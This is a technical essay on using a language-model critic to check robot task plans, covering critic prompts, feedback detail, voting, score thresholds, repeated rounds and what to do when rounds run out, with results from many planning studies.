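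This plan is still wrong, because the only gripper is holding the apple when it needs to pull the handle. A critic told to "check that containers are open before anything goes in" could easily accept it, since the plan opens the drawer before using it. The critic can catch the error only if it also checks the new step's preconditions against the state at that point.

The robot has to open the drawer first:

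| Step | Preconditions | Gripper afterwards | Apple | Mug | Drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | empty | table | table | closed |
| 1. open(drawer) | all true | empty | table | table | open |
| 2. grasp(apple) | all true | apple | gripper | table | open |
| 3. place(apple, drawer) | all true | empty | drawer | table | open |
| 4. grasp(mug) | all true | mug | drawer | gripper | open |
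| 5. place(mug, drawer) | all true | empty | drawer | drawer | open |

Both objects end up in the drawer, so the plan also reaches the goal. The user did not ask for the drawer to be closed again, so the critic shouldn't require it.

### A checklist for the prompt

These checks can go into a prompt such as the following, which is a starting point and has not been through any experiment:

```
Check this robot plan before the robot moves.

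RULES:    each command, its arguments, preconditions and effects
OBJECTS:  every object and place, with its exact name
START:    every fact that is true now
REQUEST:  the user's words and any answers to questions
GOAL:     the facts that must be true at the end
PLAN:     the numbered steps

A. Syntactic errors. For every step, check that the command is in
   RULES and has the right number and type of arguments.
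B. Hallucination errors. For every step, check that each object and
   place is in OBJECTS.
C. Logical errors. Begin with START. For each step in order:
   1. copy the command's preconditions from RULES;
   2. mark each one true or false in the current state;
   3. write the new state as a full list of true facts.
   Stop at the first false precondition.
D. Goal. If every step passed, mark each fact in GOAL true or false.
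E. Choices. List any choice the plan makes that REQUEST leaves open
   and the user would need to settle.

Do not reject a plan only because it is longer than necessary.
For each fault, give the step, the kind of error and the evidence.
End with exactly one of: ACCEPT, REJECT, GOAL NOT REACHED, ASK USER.
```

Part C requires the most writing, because the critic has to give a state for every step, but a critic without it may help little. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a critic that checked only for unknown names, wrong arguments and formatting errors, using four models on 40 solvable tasks from five planning domains. The critic never raised a model's success rate by more than five points, and for two of the models the rate fell. The errors it checked for were rare, and only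 1.3% of outputs were malformed. Under every prompting method, about half or more of the plans contained an action whose preconditions did not hold, which this critic did not check.

START has to describe the current state. If the robot has already moved something, the critic needs a new object list and a new set of facts. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues also tested a critic that reviewed each action as the agent carried it out. The critic received the same history as the agent and could not look up the current state. The agents rarely looked it up either, making about one query for every 12 actions. The share of tasks that ended in a broken precondition was almost unchanged, at 66% with the critic and 67% without it, and no model succeeded more often with the critic.

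*Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (2026) uses a similar checklist on a robot, but its verifier also gets the same camera image as the planner. The verifier must list every violation, with evidence from the image or the plan. The checks include contradictions with the scene (such as opening a drawer that is already open), missing prerequisites, and objects outside the task's list. The prompt also includes a warning to judge the plan as written, not a typical version of the task that the model remembers. An image can expose mistakes in the object list, though the critic can misread the image.

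The critic's reply needs a format that ordinary code can read. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026), a critic compares a PDDL problem with the plain-language task it came from and returns a JSON object with a true-or-false field for acceptance and a category, severity and scope for each issue. The critic is also told not to rewrite the PDDL. The same rule makes sense for robot plans, because a plan corrected by the critic would be a new, unchecked plan. The format should also leave room for the critic to write out its state tracking before the verdict, because a critic that has to output ACCEPT first commits to an answer before checking any steps.

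The critic can run checks A to E in one call or in separate calls. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has its judges assess one criterion at a time by default to avoid a halo effect, in which a good impression on one point raises the marks on others. A critic might similarly check a plan's logic less strictly because the plan is neatly formatted. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* found that checking several criteria in one call saves effort but somewhat reduces accuracy. A reasonable compromise is to run C and D together in one call, because they share the same state table, and to combine the simpler checks in another.

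### Writing the criteria before reading the plan

In the drawer example, the goal facts in the checklist follow directly from the instruction, but "tidy the table" is vaguer. If the critic defines "tidy" while looking at the plan, it may choose a definition that fits whatever the plan achieves.

*Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) proposes a remedy called self-grounded verification. In a first call, the model sees the task and the initial scene, but not the attempt it will judge, and describes how such a task is normally done. In a second call, it judges the attempt with that description in its prompt. For "tidy the table", the first call might produce "nothing left on the table except the lamp; nothing dropped; containers that were closed at the start are closed again".

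Most of their tests are about agents that use websites and computers. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge on a set of web tasks, the method raised accuracy from 65% to 76%. The judge caught 71% of failed attempts, up from 47%, but accepted 84% of successful ones, down from 90%. That is usually a good trade for a robot. Almost all of the gain depended on separating the calls, since accuracy was only 66% when one prompt asked for both the description and the verdict. Andrade and colleagues attribute this to the model's tendency to fit its description to an attempt it has already been shown.

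They also ran a small robot test in simulation. A trained controller had to assemble a frame and hang a tool on it, and a model looked at images every 20 time steps to decide whether the controller should choose new movements. The controller completed the task in 12 of 50 trials on its own, 8 of 50 with an ordinary verifier and 16 of 50 with self-grounded verification. With so few successes, chance could explain much of the difference. The model also judged movements in progress rather than a written plan.

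For a written plan, the extra call to generate criteria need not cause much delay. It doesn't depend on the plan, so it can run while the planner is working, and the critic can reuse the criteria in every later round. Showing them to the user would also be worthwhile when the request is vague, because a critic will apply mistaken criteria just as strictly as correct ones.

### Scores and thresholds

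A critic can give a score instead of a verdict, and the code can accept anything above a threshold. *LLM-Cave* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this design in a text game where an agent looks for gold in a cave with pits and a monster. The planner proposes one move at a time. The critic, which is the same model, rates the move from 0 to 1 and suggests an alternative. The agent makes the planner's move if the rating is above 0.7 and the critic's if it is lower.

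With GPT-4o-mini, the success rate rose from 44.00% to 50.67%, while the number of tokens and the time per step roughly doubled. The difference is ten games in 150, which could be luck. All the experiments with the critic used the threshold of 0.7, so they don't show whether another value would have been better. Nothing checks the critic's alternative before the agent carries it out, which is an obvious weakness for a robot.

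A threshold is useful only if good and bad plans get different scores. When Andrade and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to rate web tasks, 74% of the ratings fell between 0.9 and 1.0, although only about 47% of attempts had succeeded. Very few ratings fell in the middle of the scale, so moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 would have changed only about 4% of the verdicts. Recalibrating the scores on 605 labelled attempts barely helped.

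However, the same model was even more lenient when it could choose only between success and failure. It caught 36% of failed web attempts with those two options and 47% when it could also answer "partial success". A robot's critic could have a similar middle option, which the code would treat as a rejection. For formal preconditions, a score adds little. The drawer is either open or closed at step 2, and a rating of 0.8 would not show which fact the critic was unsure about.

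### Asking the critic more than once

Another way to make the critic more reliable is to run it several times on the same plan and count the verdicts. Bohnet and colleagues did this with the eight-example critic on the 1,000 Blocksworld problems. A majority vote among five calls raised final accuracy from 79.7% to 84.6% and increased the number of model calls from 6,300 to 14,000. Two votes gave nearly the same accuracy, 84.5%, with 12,200 calls. A tie counted as a rejection, so with two votes a plan passed only if both calls accepted it.

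In the web tasks of Andrade and colleagues, by contrast, a majority vote among eight answers hardly changed anything, and the share of failures caught went from 47% to 48%. A little arithmetic explains how both results are possible. Let *p* be the chance that a single call rejects a particular wrong plan, and suppose that the calls err independently. A majority of five then rejects it with probability

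10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵.

If *p* is 0.8, this is about 94%. If *p* is 0.48, it is about 46%, slightly worse than a single call. Majority voting makes the critic's more common answer even more likely, so it helps only if a single call catches the error more than half the time.

Another option is to accept a plan only if every call accepts it. If one call catches a wrong plan with probability *p*, two calls catch it with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)², which is 96% for *p* = 0.8 and 73% for *p* = 0.48. This rule also rejects more correct plans. If one call wrongly rejects a correct plan 10% of the time, two calls that must agree will reject it 19% of the time, while a majority of five will do so less than 1% of the time. These gains will be smaller in practice because the calls are not independent: the same model reading the same text tends to repeat its mistakes.

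The Blocksworld totals are consistent with this. If they include every vote, a round takes six calls under the five-vote majority rule and three under the stricter two-vote rule. That gives an average of about 2.3 rounds per problem for the majority rule and 4.1 for the stricter one. The critic calls within a round can run in parallel, so using five votes instead of two may cost slightly more but shorten the robot's wait.

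## Sending objections back to the planner

When the critic rejects a plan, the planner needs a message about it. In the drawer example, the first plan put an apple into a closed drawer, left out a location and used a spoon that wasn't there. The message about it could take any of these forms:

| Amount of detail | Message |
|---|---|
| Bare verdict | "The plan is wrong." |
| First error | "Step 2 fails because the drawer is closed." |
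| All errors | The same, plus "Step 4 has no location" and "There is no spoon." |
| Proposed repair | "Open the drawer before step 1." |

The designer also has to decide whether the critic writes its objections as free text or in a fixed form, and how many rejected plans to keep in the planner's prompt.

### How much detail helps

The effect of more detailed feedback is hard to study when the critic is a language model, because longer messages leave more room for mistakes. Two studies avoided this problem by giving GPT-4 feedback from a sound validator. Every message was correct, and only the amount of detail varied.

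Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati ran the first comparison on Blocksworld, in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* The first-error message named the first impossible action and its unmet preconditions, or the unmet goals if every action could be carried out. The all-errors message listed every action with an unmet precondition and any unmet goals.

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, added three more puzzles and a condition without feedback. In that condition, GPT-4 repeatedly received the original prompt, with no record of its earlier attempts, until the validator accepted an answer or the attempts ran out. Two of the new puzzles don't involve plans. In graph coloring, GPT-4 must color the points of a network so that no two connected points match, and in Game of 24 it must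 combine four numbers to make 24.

| Puzzle | One attempt | Bare verdict | First error | All errors | 15 fresh attempts | 25 fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (2023) | 40% | 74% | 86% | 86% | | |
| Blocksworld (2024) | 40% | 60% | 87% | 83% | 68% | 72% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 10% | 8% | 6% | 9% | 14% |
| Graph coloring | 16% | 38% | 37% | 34% | 40% | 44% |
| Game of 24 | 5% | 36% | 38% | | 28% | 42% |

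The three feedback conditions in the first row used 50 problems each, and all the other figures come from 100.

In the 2024 results for Blocksworld, the closest of these puzzles to robot manipulation, naming the first error raised accuracy from 60% to 87%, far more than chance would explain. The gap in the 2023 results is only six problems out of 50, so it could be luck. Listing the remaining errors did not help any further in either study. Both papers conclude that the amount of detail matters little, which is a fair reading of the last three rows but not of Blocksworld.

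A likely reason for the difference is that an unmet precondition often points to the missing action. If a block can't move because another block is on top of it, the planner has to move the top block first. In Game of 24, knowing that an expression equals 15 hardly narrows down which expression equals 24. In graph coloring, changing one point to fix a clash can easily create another. But adding detail didn't help in Mystery Blocksworld, which has the same structure as Blocksworld, so the planner probably also has to understand the words in the message. Robot commands usually have ordinary names, so Blocksworld is the better guide to how robot planners will respond.

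Detailed feedback can save time even when it doesn't change the final result. In the 2023 experiment, GPT-4 took an average of 5.38 rounds when told only whether its plan was valid, 4.18 when told the first error and 4.42 when told all the errors.

The good results for fresh attempts depend on the validator. Suppose each attempt is correct with probability *p*, and a critic has a false acceptance rate *f* and a false rejection rate *r*. If the attempts are independent, an accepted plan is correct with probability

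*p*(1 − *r*) / [*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*f*].

With a sound validator, *f* = 0 and extra attempts can only help. When *f* is above zero, extra attempts still make the critic more likely to accept a plan, but they don't make an accepted plan more likely to be correct. For example, with *p* = 40%, *f* = 25% and *r* = 10%, only about 71% of accepted plans are correct after any number of attempts.

### Detail in robot tasks and in training

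Raman and colleagues compared levels of detail in error feedback on household tasks, using GPT-3-era models. When an action failed, the planner received "Task Failed", "I cannot" followed by the action and object, or an explanation of the cause. Here too, the feedback did not depend on a language model's judgement.

On Spot, a four-legged robot with one arm, human raters judged 18% of plans correct with the first message, 20% with the second and 32% with the third. Trying the next most likely actions without feedback reached 13%, and took about 13 corrections per plan instead of about two. However, the Spot test covered only six tasks in two scenes. In a much larger simulated test, the three messages gave 41%, 42% and 43%. Adding three examples of errors and their corrections to the explained message raised accuracy to 45% on Spot and 47% in simulation. Such examples may be worth including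 in the planner's prompt, even though worked examples in the critic's prompt barely helped in Blocksworld.

Detail also helped in *Teaching LLMs to Plan* (Verma, La and colleagues, 2025), which used VAL's feedback to train models. One version of the feedback marked each action as valid or invalid, and the other also gave the reason. Adding the reasons raised the accuracy of Llama-3-8B from 89% to 94% on Blocksworld, from 49% to 64% on Mystery Blocksworld and from 72% to 79% on Logistics. These results suggest that an explanation contains useful information beyond the location of the error, but they don't show how well a planner can use it within one conversation, because the trained models planned without feedback.

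### First error, all errors or a repair

The experiments with GPT-4 give little reason to list every logical error. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners* (Kumar and Cohen, 2026) focuses on the first error because, as in the drawer example, later errors may only be consequences of it.

They tested this with Claude Haiku 4.5 in mazes. A simulator found errors in the model's routes through 60 training mazes, and each correction became a short example in the prompt for new mazes. The model solved 57 of 100 new mazes when the examples corrected first errors, 56 when they corrected all errors, and 46 when they corrected last errors. These corrections were general lessons rather than replies to a current plan, but the outcome agrees with the Blocksworld result.

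Kumar and Cohen also tested unreliable corrections. Success fell from 55% with correct examples to 35% when they randomly corrupted half of the examples. It was also 35% when Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the corrections, even though the simulator still located each error. A language-model critic has to find the error as well as explain it, and finding it can be harder. In experiments by Stechly and colleagues, GPT-4 acted as a critic on 100 Blocksworld plans that each contained an impossible action. It correctly identified the first such action and its unmet preconditions in only 8 of them. A language-model critic will therefore probably improve plans less than a validator's detailed feedback does.

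Syntactic and hallucination errors don't depend on earlier steps. A missing location in step 4 is an error whatever happens in step 2, so the critic can report all such errors at once and save rounds of feedback.

It is riskier for the critic to propose a repair than to describe the error. In the drawer example, the obvious repair failed because the gripper was already full. The critic can instead give the planner the unmet precondition and the state at that point, and let the planner work out where the new action belongs. If the critic does suggest a repair, the planner should treat it as optional.

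### Free text or a fixed form

*CoPAL* (2023), a system that corrects robot plans, divides each feedback message into an "Error" (the command that failed), a "Reason" and a "Suggestion" for resolving the problem. In some of their critic prompts, Stechly and colleagues used a stricter format, a JSON object with a true-or-false verdict and either the first impossible action with its unmet preconditions or the unmet goals.

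The form of the corrections may not matter much. Most of those in Kumar and Cohen's experiments looked like examples from computer code, but they also tried plain sentences. When the prompt included a drawing of the maze, the plain sentences raised success from 19% to 59%, close to the 57% for the code-like format. The two versions also used different base prompts, so the comparison is rough.

A fixed form is useful mainly because ordinary code can check the objection before the planner receives it. If the objection refers to step 9 of a six-step plan, or cites a precondition that the command doesn't have, the code can prompt the critic again. The planner needs only the critic's conclusion and the facts that support it, not the critic's full state tracking.

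### Keeping or dropping the failed plans

Keeping rejected plans in the prompt can lead the planner to make the same mistakes again, although the usual argument for keeping them is that they help it avoid repeating those plans.

In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models problems in mathematics, science, code and puzzles, with and without failed solutions in the prompt. They told the models to verify the failed solutions before writing a new one. The failed solutions typically lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points. Qwen3-32B solved 78% of a set of Game of 24 problems from scratch, 43% after seeing one failed attempt and 25% after seeing two. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were tested only on mathematics, lost much less accuracy, and sometimes none.

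In Game of 24, new solutions were closer in structure to the failed ones than solutions written from scratch were, even when the failed solutions were labelled as wrong and the model was warned not to copy them. The label resembles a bare verdict because it didn't identify a specific fault.

This may be why the bare verdict did no better than fresh attempts in Blocksworld. Given the bare verdict and all its failed plans, the planner reached 60% accuracy, while 15 fresh attempts without any history reached 68%, a difference that could be chance. Adding the first error to the same history raised accuracy to 87%, so a specific objection can outweigh the influence of the old plans. Stechly and colleagues did not test first-error feedback without the older plans, so it is unclear whether the history contributed anything.

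Including the history also makes prompts longer. If each round adds *L* tokens, the planner processes a total of *L*·*k*(*k* − 1)/2 tokens of history over *k* rounds, or 105*L* over 15 rounds.

A reasonable compromise is to keep the latest rejected plan with its objection and reduce older rounds to the facts the critic established, such as "opening the drawer needs an empty gripper". The planner may still not act on a correct objection. *Feedback Friction* (2025) found that models resist outside feedback for reasons its experiments could not identify, and that changing how answers were sampled brought only modest improvements. Ordinary code can at least check whether the planner has changed the step the critic objected to.

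### Critiques of household plans

Hariharan and colleagues tested detailed critiques on household tasks. They took 100 episodes from TEACh, a dataset in which people operated a simulated household agent, and labelled by hand the errors among 1,408 actions. The episodes cover 15 kinds of task, such as making coffee or setting a table.

Each critique consists of a step number, a type and a reason. The type is either REMOVE, for actions that are redundant or contradict the goal or an earlier step, or MISSING, for actions the task still needs. The critic comments on each action in ordinary language and adds a tag where it finds an error. The planner then applies the critiques, with instructions to make only necessary changes, and the process repeats for up to five rounds. Because every critique is also a proposed edit, a false objection does more harm than it would if the planner could ignore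 it.

The table below gives each critic's recall (the share of labelled errors it flagged) and precision (the share of its flags that were correct). The ranges cover the four planner models that worked with each critic.

| Critic | Recall, one pass | Precision, one pass | Recall, repeated rounds | Precision, repeated rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 80% | 93% | 85–90% | 80–91% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 100% | 62–68% | 98–100% |
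| Gemini 2.5 | 74% | 90% | 84–89% | 96–99% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 74% | 85% | 75–81% | 89–93% |
| Hand-written rules | 22% | 71% | | |

All four models did far better than the rules. Further rounds helped o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 find more errors, but did not improve DeepSeek-R1's recall. The paper's headline figures of 90% recall and 100% precision come from different pairs of models. Using Gemini 2.5 as both critic and planner gave the best balance, with 89% recall and 99% precision.

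These rates apply to single actions, so they look better than the rates for whole plans. If a plan contains three errors and the critic has an independent 80% chance of catching each one, it catches all three only about half the time.

The critics were good at finding obvious problems, such as turning off a microwave that was never on, picking up a remote control during a cooking task, or slicing bread without assembling the sandwich. They often missed inefficiencies that stretched over many steps, such as picking up an object long before using it. They also wrongly flagged necessary preparations and repeated actions. In one episode, a person put a plate on the table and then went back for a second one, and the critic marked the second trip as redundant. Both plates appeared in the action list as "Plate", so distinct names might have prevented this mistake.

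The share of sequences that had settled was 62% after one round, 89% after two and 96.5% after three. Hariharan and colleagues report 98.5% after four rounds and 99.7% after five. A sequence settles when the critic stops objecting, so a settled sequence may still contain errors that the critic overlooked.

Their argument for convergence has a similar gap. They write *E*⁽ᵏ⁾ for the number of errors after round *k* and assume that a round never increases the expected number. From this they move to a stronger condition:

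𝔼[*E*⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾] ≤ (1 − *δ*) 𝔼[*E*⁽ᵏ⁾], for some *δ* > 0.

The stronger condition doesn't follow from the first assumption, because a number that never rises can stay the same. If the stronger condition held in every round, the expected number of errors would shrink towards zero, but even the critic with the highest recall left 10% of the labelled errors unflagged. The argument therefore assumes, without proving, that error counts fall.

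The original action sequences came from people, so the study did not test self-critique. Many of the labelled errors were only wasted effort, which a robot's critic should usually tolerate. The study is stronger evidence that step-by-step critiques can help clean up recorded plans than that they make new robot plans safe.

### Explaining an error by undoing the action

*Self-Corrective Task Planning by Inverse Prompting with Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents a way for a model to produce better explanations when it checks its own robot plans. For each action, the model writes the resulting state, applies the opposite action and compares the outcome with the original state. If the two don't match, the difference becomes the feedback.

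In one example, a robot is in room 1 and the plan is to pick up a ball in room 2. In an ordinary self-check, the model rejected the action but gave the wrong reason, that the ball was not in room 2. With inverse prompting, the model generated a resulting state in which the robot was in room 2, then undid the action by dropping the ball, which left the robot in room 2. Comparing this with the starting state showed that the robot's location didn't match, and the model correctly objected that the robot was in the wrong room.

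Lee and colleagues tested the method on 120 problems per model, which involved moving balls between rooms, stacking blocks and distributing ingredients among pots. GPT-4o-mini succeeded on 78% with inverse prompting, 70% with hand-written rules, 61% with an ordinary self-check and 54% without any check. Gemini 1.5 Flash succeeded on 89%, 89%, 72% and 59%, respectively.

A block-stacking task on a real arm also showed why the content of an objection matters. The ordinary self-check detected an impossible action, but its unhelpful explanation led to another impossible action. The check did not flag the second one, and the arm collided with the blocks. With inverse prompting, the explanation led to a correct plan.

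However, comparing the result with the original state can miss errors. Suppose the model checks the step that puts the apple into the closed drawer and writes that the apple is now inside. Undoing the step returns the apple to the gripper, and the drawer is closed both before and after, so the model finds no difference. An explicit list of preconditions would catch this error. Some actions, such as slicing bread, also can't be reversed. Lee and colleagues didn't compare their method with a self-check that lists every precondition, so part of the gain may come from the additional reasoning rather than the reversal.

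### A sample feedback message

The message below rejects the first plan in the drawer example. It gives the first logical error and the state at that point, and lists the syntactic and hallucination errors separately. It also includes the rule that makes the obvious repair fail, and states that the critic has not checked the logic of the later steps. Like the critic's prompt, the message is a starting point and has not been tested in an experiment.

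```
PLAN 1: REJECTED

First logical error
  Step:          2, place(apple, drawer)
  Precondition:  the drawer is open
  State:         drawer closed; gripper holds apple; mug on table
  Related rule:  open(drawer) needs an empty gripper

Other errors
  Step 4, place(mug): syntactic error; the location is missing
  Steps 5 and 6: hallucination error; spoon is not in OBJECTS

Not checked
  Logical errors after step 2

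Correct these errors and write out the complete new plan.
Change other steps only where the corrections require it.
```

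## Handling disagreement and deciding when to stop

The planner and critic exchange plans and objections until the critic accepts a plan or they reach the round limit. The critic's acceptance is evidence that the plan is correct, but that evidence is weaker if the critic often accepts wrong plans.

### What agreement shows

Let *p* be the chance that the planner writes a correct plan in a given round, *a* the critic's acceptance rate for correct plans, and *f* its false acceptance rate. In each round, the critic accepts a correct plan with probability *pa*, accepts a wrong plan with probability (1 − *p*)*f*, and otherwise rejects the plan and starts another round. The chance that an accepted plan is correct therefore follows the same formula as for fresh attempts, with *a* in place of 1 − *r*:

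*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The denominator is the chance that a round ends in acceptance. If that chance stays the same, the loop takes 1 / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*f*) rounds on average, just as a die takes six throws on average to show a six. With *p* = 0.4 and *a* = 0.9, the results are:

| False acceptance rate *f* | Accepted plans that are correct | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2.8 |
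| 0.2 | 75% | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 55% | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 43% | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 40% | 1.1 |

A lax critic agrees sooner, so quick agreement doesn't show that a plan is good. In the last row, the critic accepts wrong plans as readily as correct ones, so the plans it approves are correct 40% of the time, the same as the planner's plans without a critic. Similarly, in the Blocksworld experiments in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, the critic with the shortest prompt needed the fewest rounds and left the most wrong plans.

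Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, define "verifier gain" as the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the solver's own accuracy. In the table, the gain is 35 points at *f* = 0.2 and only 3 points at *f* = 0.8. They used the gain to predict how much a solver improves when it retries until the verifier accepts an answer, and compared the predictions with the actual improvement for 144 pairs of models on mathematics, logic and knowledge questions. The predictions were more accurate with a limit of ten attempts than with three. A designer can estimate the gain without running the whole loop, by collecting one round of verdicts on plans of known quality. The solvers in the study received no feedback between attempts, so a planner that learns from objections could do better.

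### Why hard tasks break the formula

The formula assumes that rounds are independent and that *p*, *a* and *f* are the same for every task. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, shows how inaccurate such assumptions can be. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct answer 96% of the time. The measured solve rates gave only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Verdicts are also correlated, so asking for another one often repeats the mistake. On another set of mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers passed at least six of eight language-model judges.

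For a robot, this matters because the tasks that remain after a few rounds are mostly the hard ones. Suppose that half of all tasks are easy, with *p* = 0.8, and the planner can never solve the other half. The average is still 0.4. With *a* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.2, the outcomes for different round limits are:

| Round limit | Correct plan accepted | Wrong plan accepted | No plan accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
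| 1 | 36% | 12% | 52% |
| 3 | 47% | 27% | 26% |
| 10 | 47% | 47% | 5% |

With one round, 75% of the accepted plans are correct, as the formula predicts, but with ten rounds only half are. Per 100 tasks, rounds 4 to 10 add less than one correct plan and about 20 wrong ones, because by then the loop has finished almost all of the easy tasks.

Real loops are usually less extreme, since a good objection can make a hard task solvable. In Blocksworld, much of the improvement came from the first revision, but accuracy kept rising over later ones. False acceptances also accumulated from round to round. The right limit depends on the planner, the critic and the tasks. To find it, a designer can run the loop on tasks with a sound validator and count the correct and false acceptances in each round. The loop should stop before the round in which new false acceptances are expected to do more harm than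 new correct plans do good. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied programs checked by incomplete tests and found that the best number of attempts was often below ten when wrong answers were penalized.

*Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2026) gives a formal method for deciding when to accept a proposal. It addresses the risk that a generator adapting to a verifier's feedback may find proposals that exploit the verifier's weaknesses. The method uses past runs in which the correctness of every proposal is known. In each round, it turns the verifier's recent scores into an e-value, a number that averages at most 1 when the proposal is wrong. A wrong proposal therefore reaches an e-value of 100 at most 1% of the time. If a loop has ten rounds and accepts only proposals that reach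 100, the chance that it accepts a wrong one is at most 10%, however the generator adapts.

This guarantee needs a lot of data. The e-value can't exceed one plus the number of wrong proposals logged for the same round, so a value of 100 requires at least 99 wrong proposals. The new run must also come from the same distribution as the logged ones, so changing the planner, critic or type of task would require new logs. Hegazy and colleagues also use the logs to relax the threshold where the data allow it. They tested the method on synthetic data and protein design, not on robot plans.

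### When the critic's objection is wrong

If the critic rejects a correct plan, the planner can follow the objection and possibly spoil the plan, or resubmit it unchanged. In *MultiTalk*, Devarakonda and colleagues found that the critic usually approved plans for relatively simple tasks that the planner could solve alone. When the critic did raise an imaginary fault, the planner often resubmitted the same plan, and the critic then approved it. They concluded that the dialogue also corrects the critic's mistakes.

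The same behaviour could let a real error through, because the critic may be deferring to the planner. Devarakonda and colleagues did not report how often the planner returned a plan unchanged or how many of those plans were correct.

Their interpretation is plausible for easy tasks but much less plausible for hard ones. Suppose a critic accepts 90% of correct plans (*a* = 0.9) and 20% of wrong ones (*f* = 0.2), and it checks 1,000 plans. If the planner is right 95% of the time, the critic rejects 95 correct plans and 40 wrong ones. About 70% of its rejections are then mistakes, so it would often be right to give way. If the planner is right only 40% of the time, the critic rejects 40 correct plans and 480 wrong ones, so about 92% of the rejected plans are wrong. Giving way would then be safe only if the planner were very good at recognising which of its rejected plans were correct.

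A different verdict on an unchanged plan may also be noise. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare pairs of chatbot answers to 500 prompts, then repeated the procedure unchanged. The outcome differed on 21.2% of prompts, even at temperature zero, the setting meant to minimise randomness. The rate may be different for accepting or rejecting robot plans. But if a critic accepted a wrong plan with probability *f* = 0.2, independently each time, a planner that kept resubmitting that plan would get it accepted within five tries 67% of the time.

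Ordinary code can prevent this by comparing each plan with those the critic has already rejected. An identical plan should stay rejected unless something relevant has changed, such as the object list or the user's answer. The planner also needs a way to dispute a false objection, preferably by naming the fact it disputes. In the bottle-and-box example, the critic objected that the bottle was still at the destination of step 4. The planner could reply that step 1 had already removed it, and code that tracks the objects' positions could check this. If code can't check the fact, a new critic instance without the earlier conversation could.

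It is safer to pass on only the disputed fact, not the planner's wider defence of its plan. In *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026), the planner explains how its plan avoids each harm, but the system withholds this explanation from the judge so that a persuasive argument can't make up for an unsafe plan. The drawback is that the judge also can't use the explanation to find its own mistakes.

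### What happens when the rounds run out

A round limit guarantees that the loop ends, but it doesn't make the last plan any better. According to *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026), which studies pairs of models that write and criticise text, the usual practice is to run a fixed number of rounds and return whatever the loop last produced. Several planning systems do the same:

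| System | Limit | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| *MultiTalk* | 10 loops | returns the planner's latest output |
| Bohnet and colleagues | 11 plans | returns the last plan |
| Hariharan and colleagues | 5 rounds | returns the last revised plan |
| Eze and Crick | 2 new attempts after the first | executes an unverified plan |
| *RoCo* | a set number of attempts | ends the round without moving the robots |

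These leftover plans differ in how doubtful they are. In the Blocksworld loop, the critic has read and rejected the last plan. That loop can also stop early if the growing history exceeds the prompt's length limit, as happened with Mini-Grid, and it then returns the previous plan, which the critic has also rejected. In the household loop, the planner applies the fifth set of critiques and the program returns the result without the critic reading it. For a leftover *MultiTalk* plan, the critic may have rejected it, or may have approved it before it failed in the simulator.

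Returning the last plan is reasonable in a benchmark, because a validator scores it afterwards and a wrong guess carries no penalty, but on a robot the next piece of software may treat any returned plan as approved.

*RoCo* (Mandi, Jain and Song, 2023) gives each of several robots a GPT-4 instance, and the instances discuss who should do what. Programs then check the joint plan for format, task rules, reach and collisions. If no plan passes within the allowed attempts, the robots stay still and a new round of discussion begins. After a set number of such rounds, the task counts as failed. Stopping is easier to justify with these checks than with a language-model critic, because a failed check usually points to a real problem.

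Eze and Crick's results show why a designer might let a robot act without the critic's approval. Their critic is a trained network, not a language model, and it scores a predicted outcome made of numerical visual features. With their own prediction model, it approved every plan that the robot executed. With a weaker prediction model, 38% of the executed plans still had no approval when the attempts ran out. These plans succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 59% for approved plans. Approval was therefore almost useless for predicting success, and refusing to execute the unapproved plans would have prevented more successes than failures. The comparison covered only 60 episodes with small blocks, and 95% of the executed plans were correct, so most failures came from fumbled movements.

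Eze and Crick could discover this only because they recorded which plans had approval. This is a good reason to keep "approved" and "out of rounds" as separate outcomes, whatever the robot does next. If a program merges them, its success rate mixes two groups of plans, and nobody can tell whether the critic's approval means anything. A useful record might look like this:

```
status:          OUT_OF_ROUNDS   (or APPROVED, DISPUTED, ASK_USER)
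plan:            version 5
critic:          rejected version 5
simulator:       not run
open objection:  step 2 needs an empty gripper; it holds the apple
```

A fact is "disputed" if the planner and critic still disagree about it. Once neither model changes its answer, the remaining rounds are pointless.

When a plan lacks approval, the safest default is usually to refuse and explain why. Refusing is simple before the robot has moved, but if the arm is already holding something, the program needs a safe way to put it down. Instead of refusing, the robot may be able to do less than the user asked. In *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots*, the system revises the goal when it runs out of attempts. If the new goal is infeasible, unsafe or the same as the old one, the system commits to no plan.

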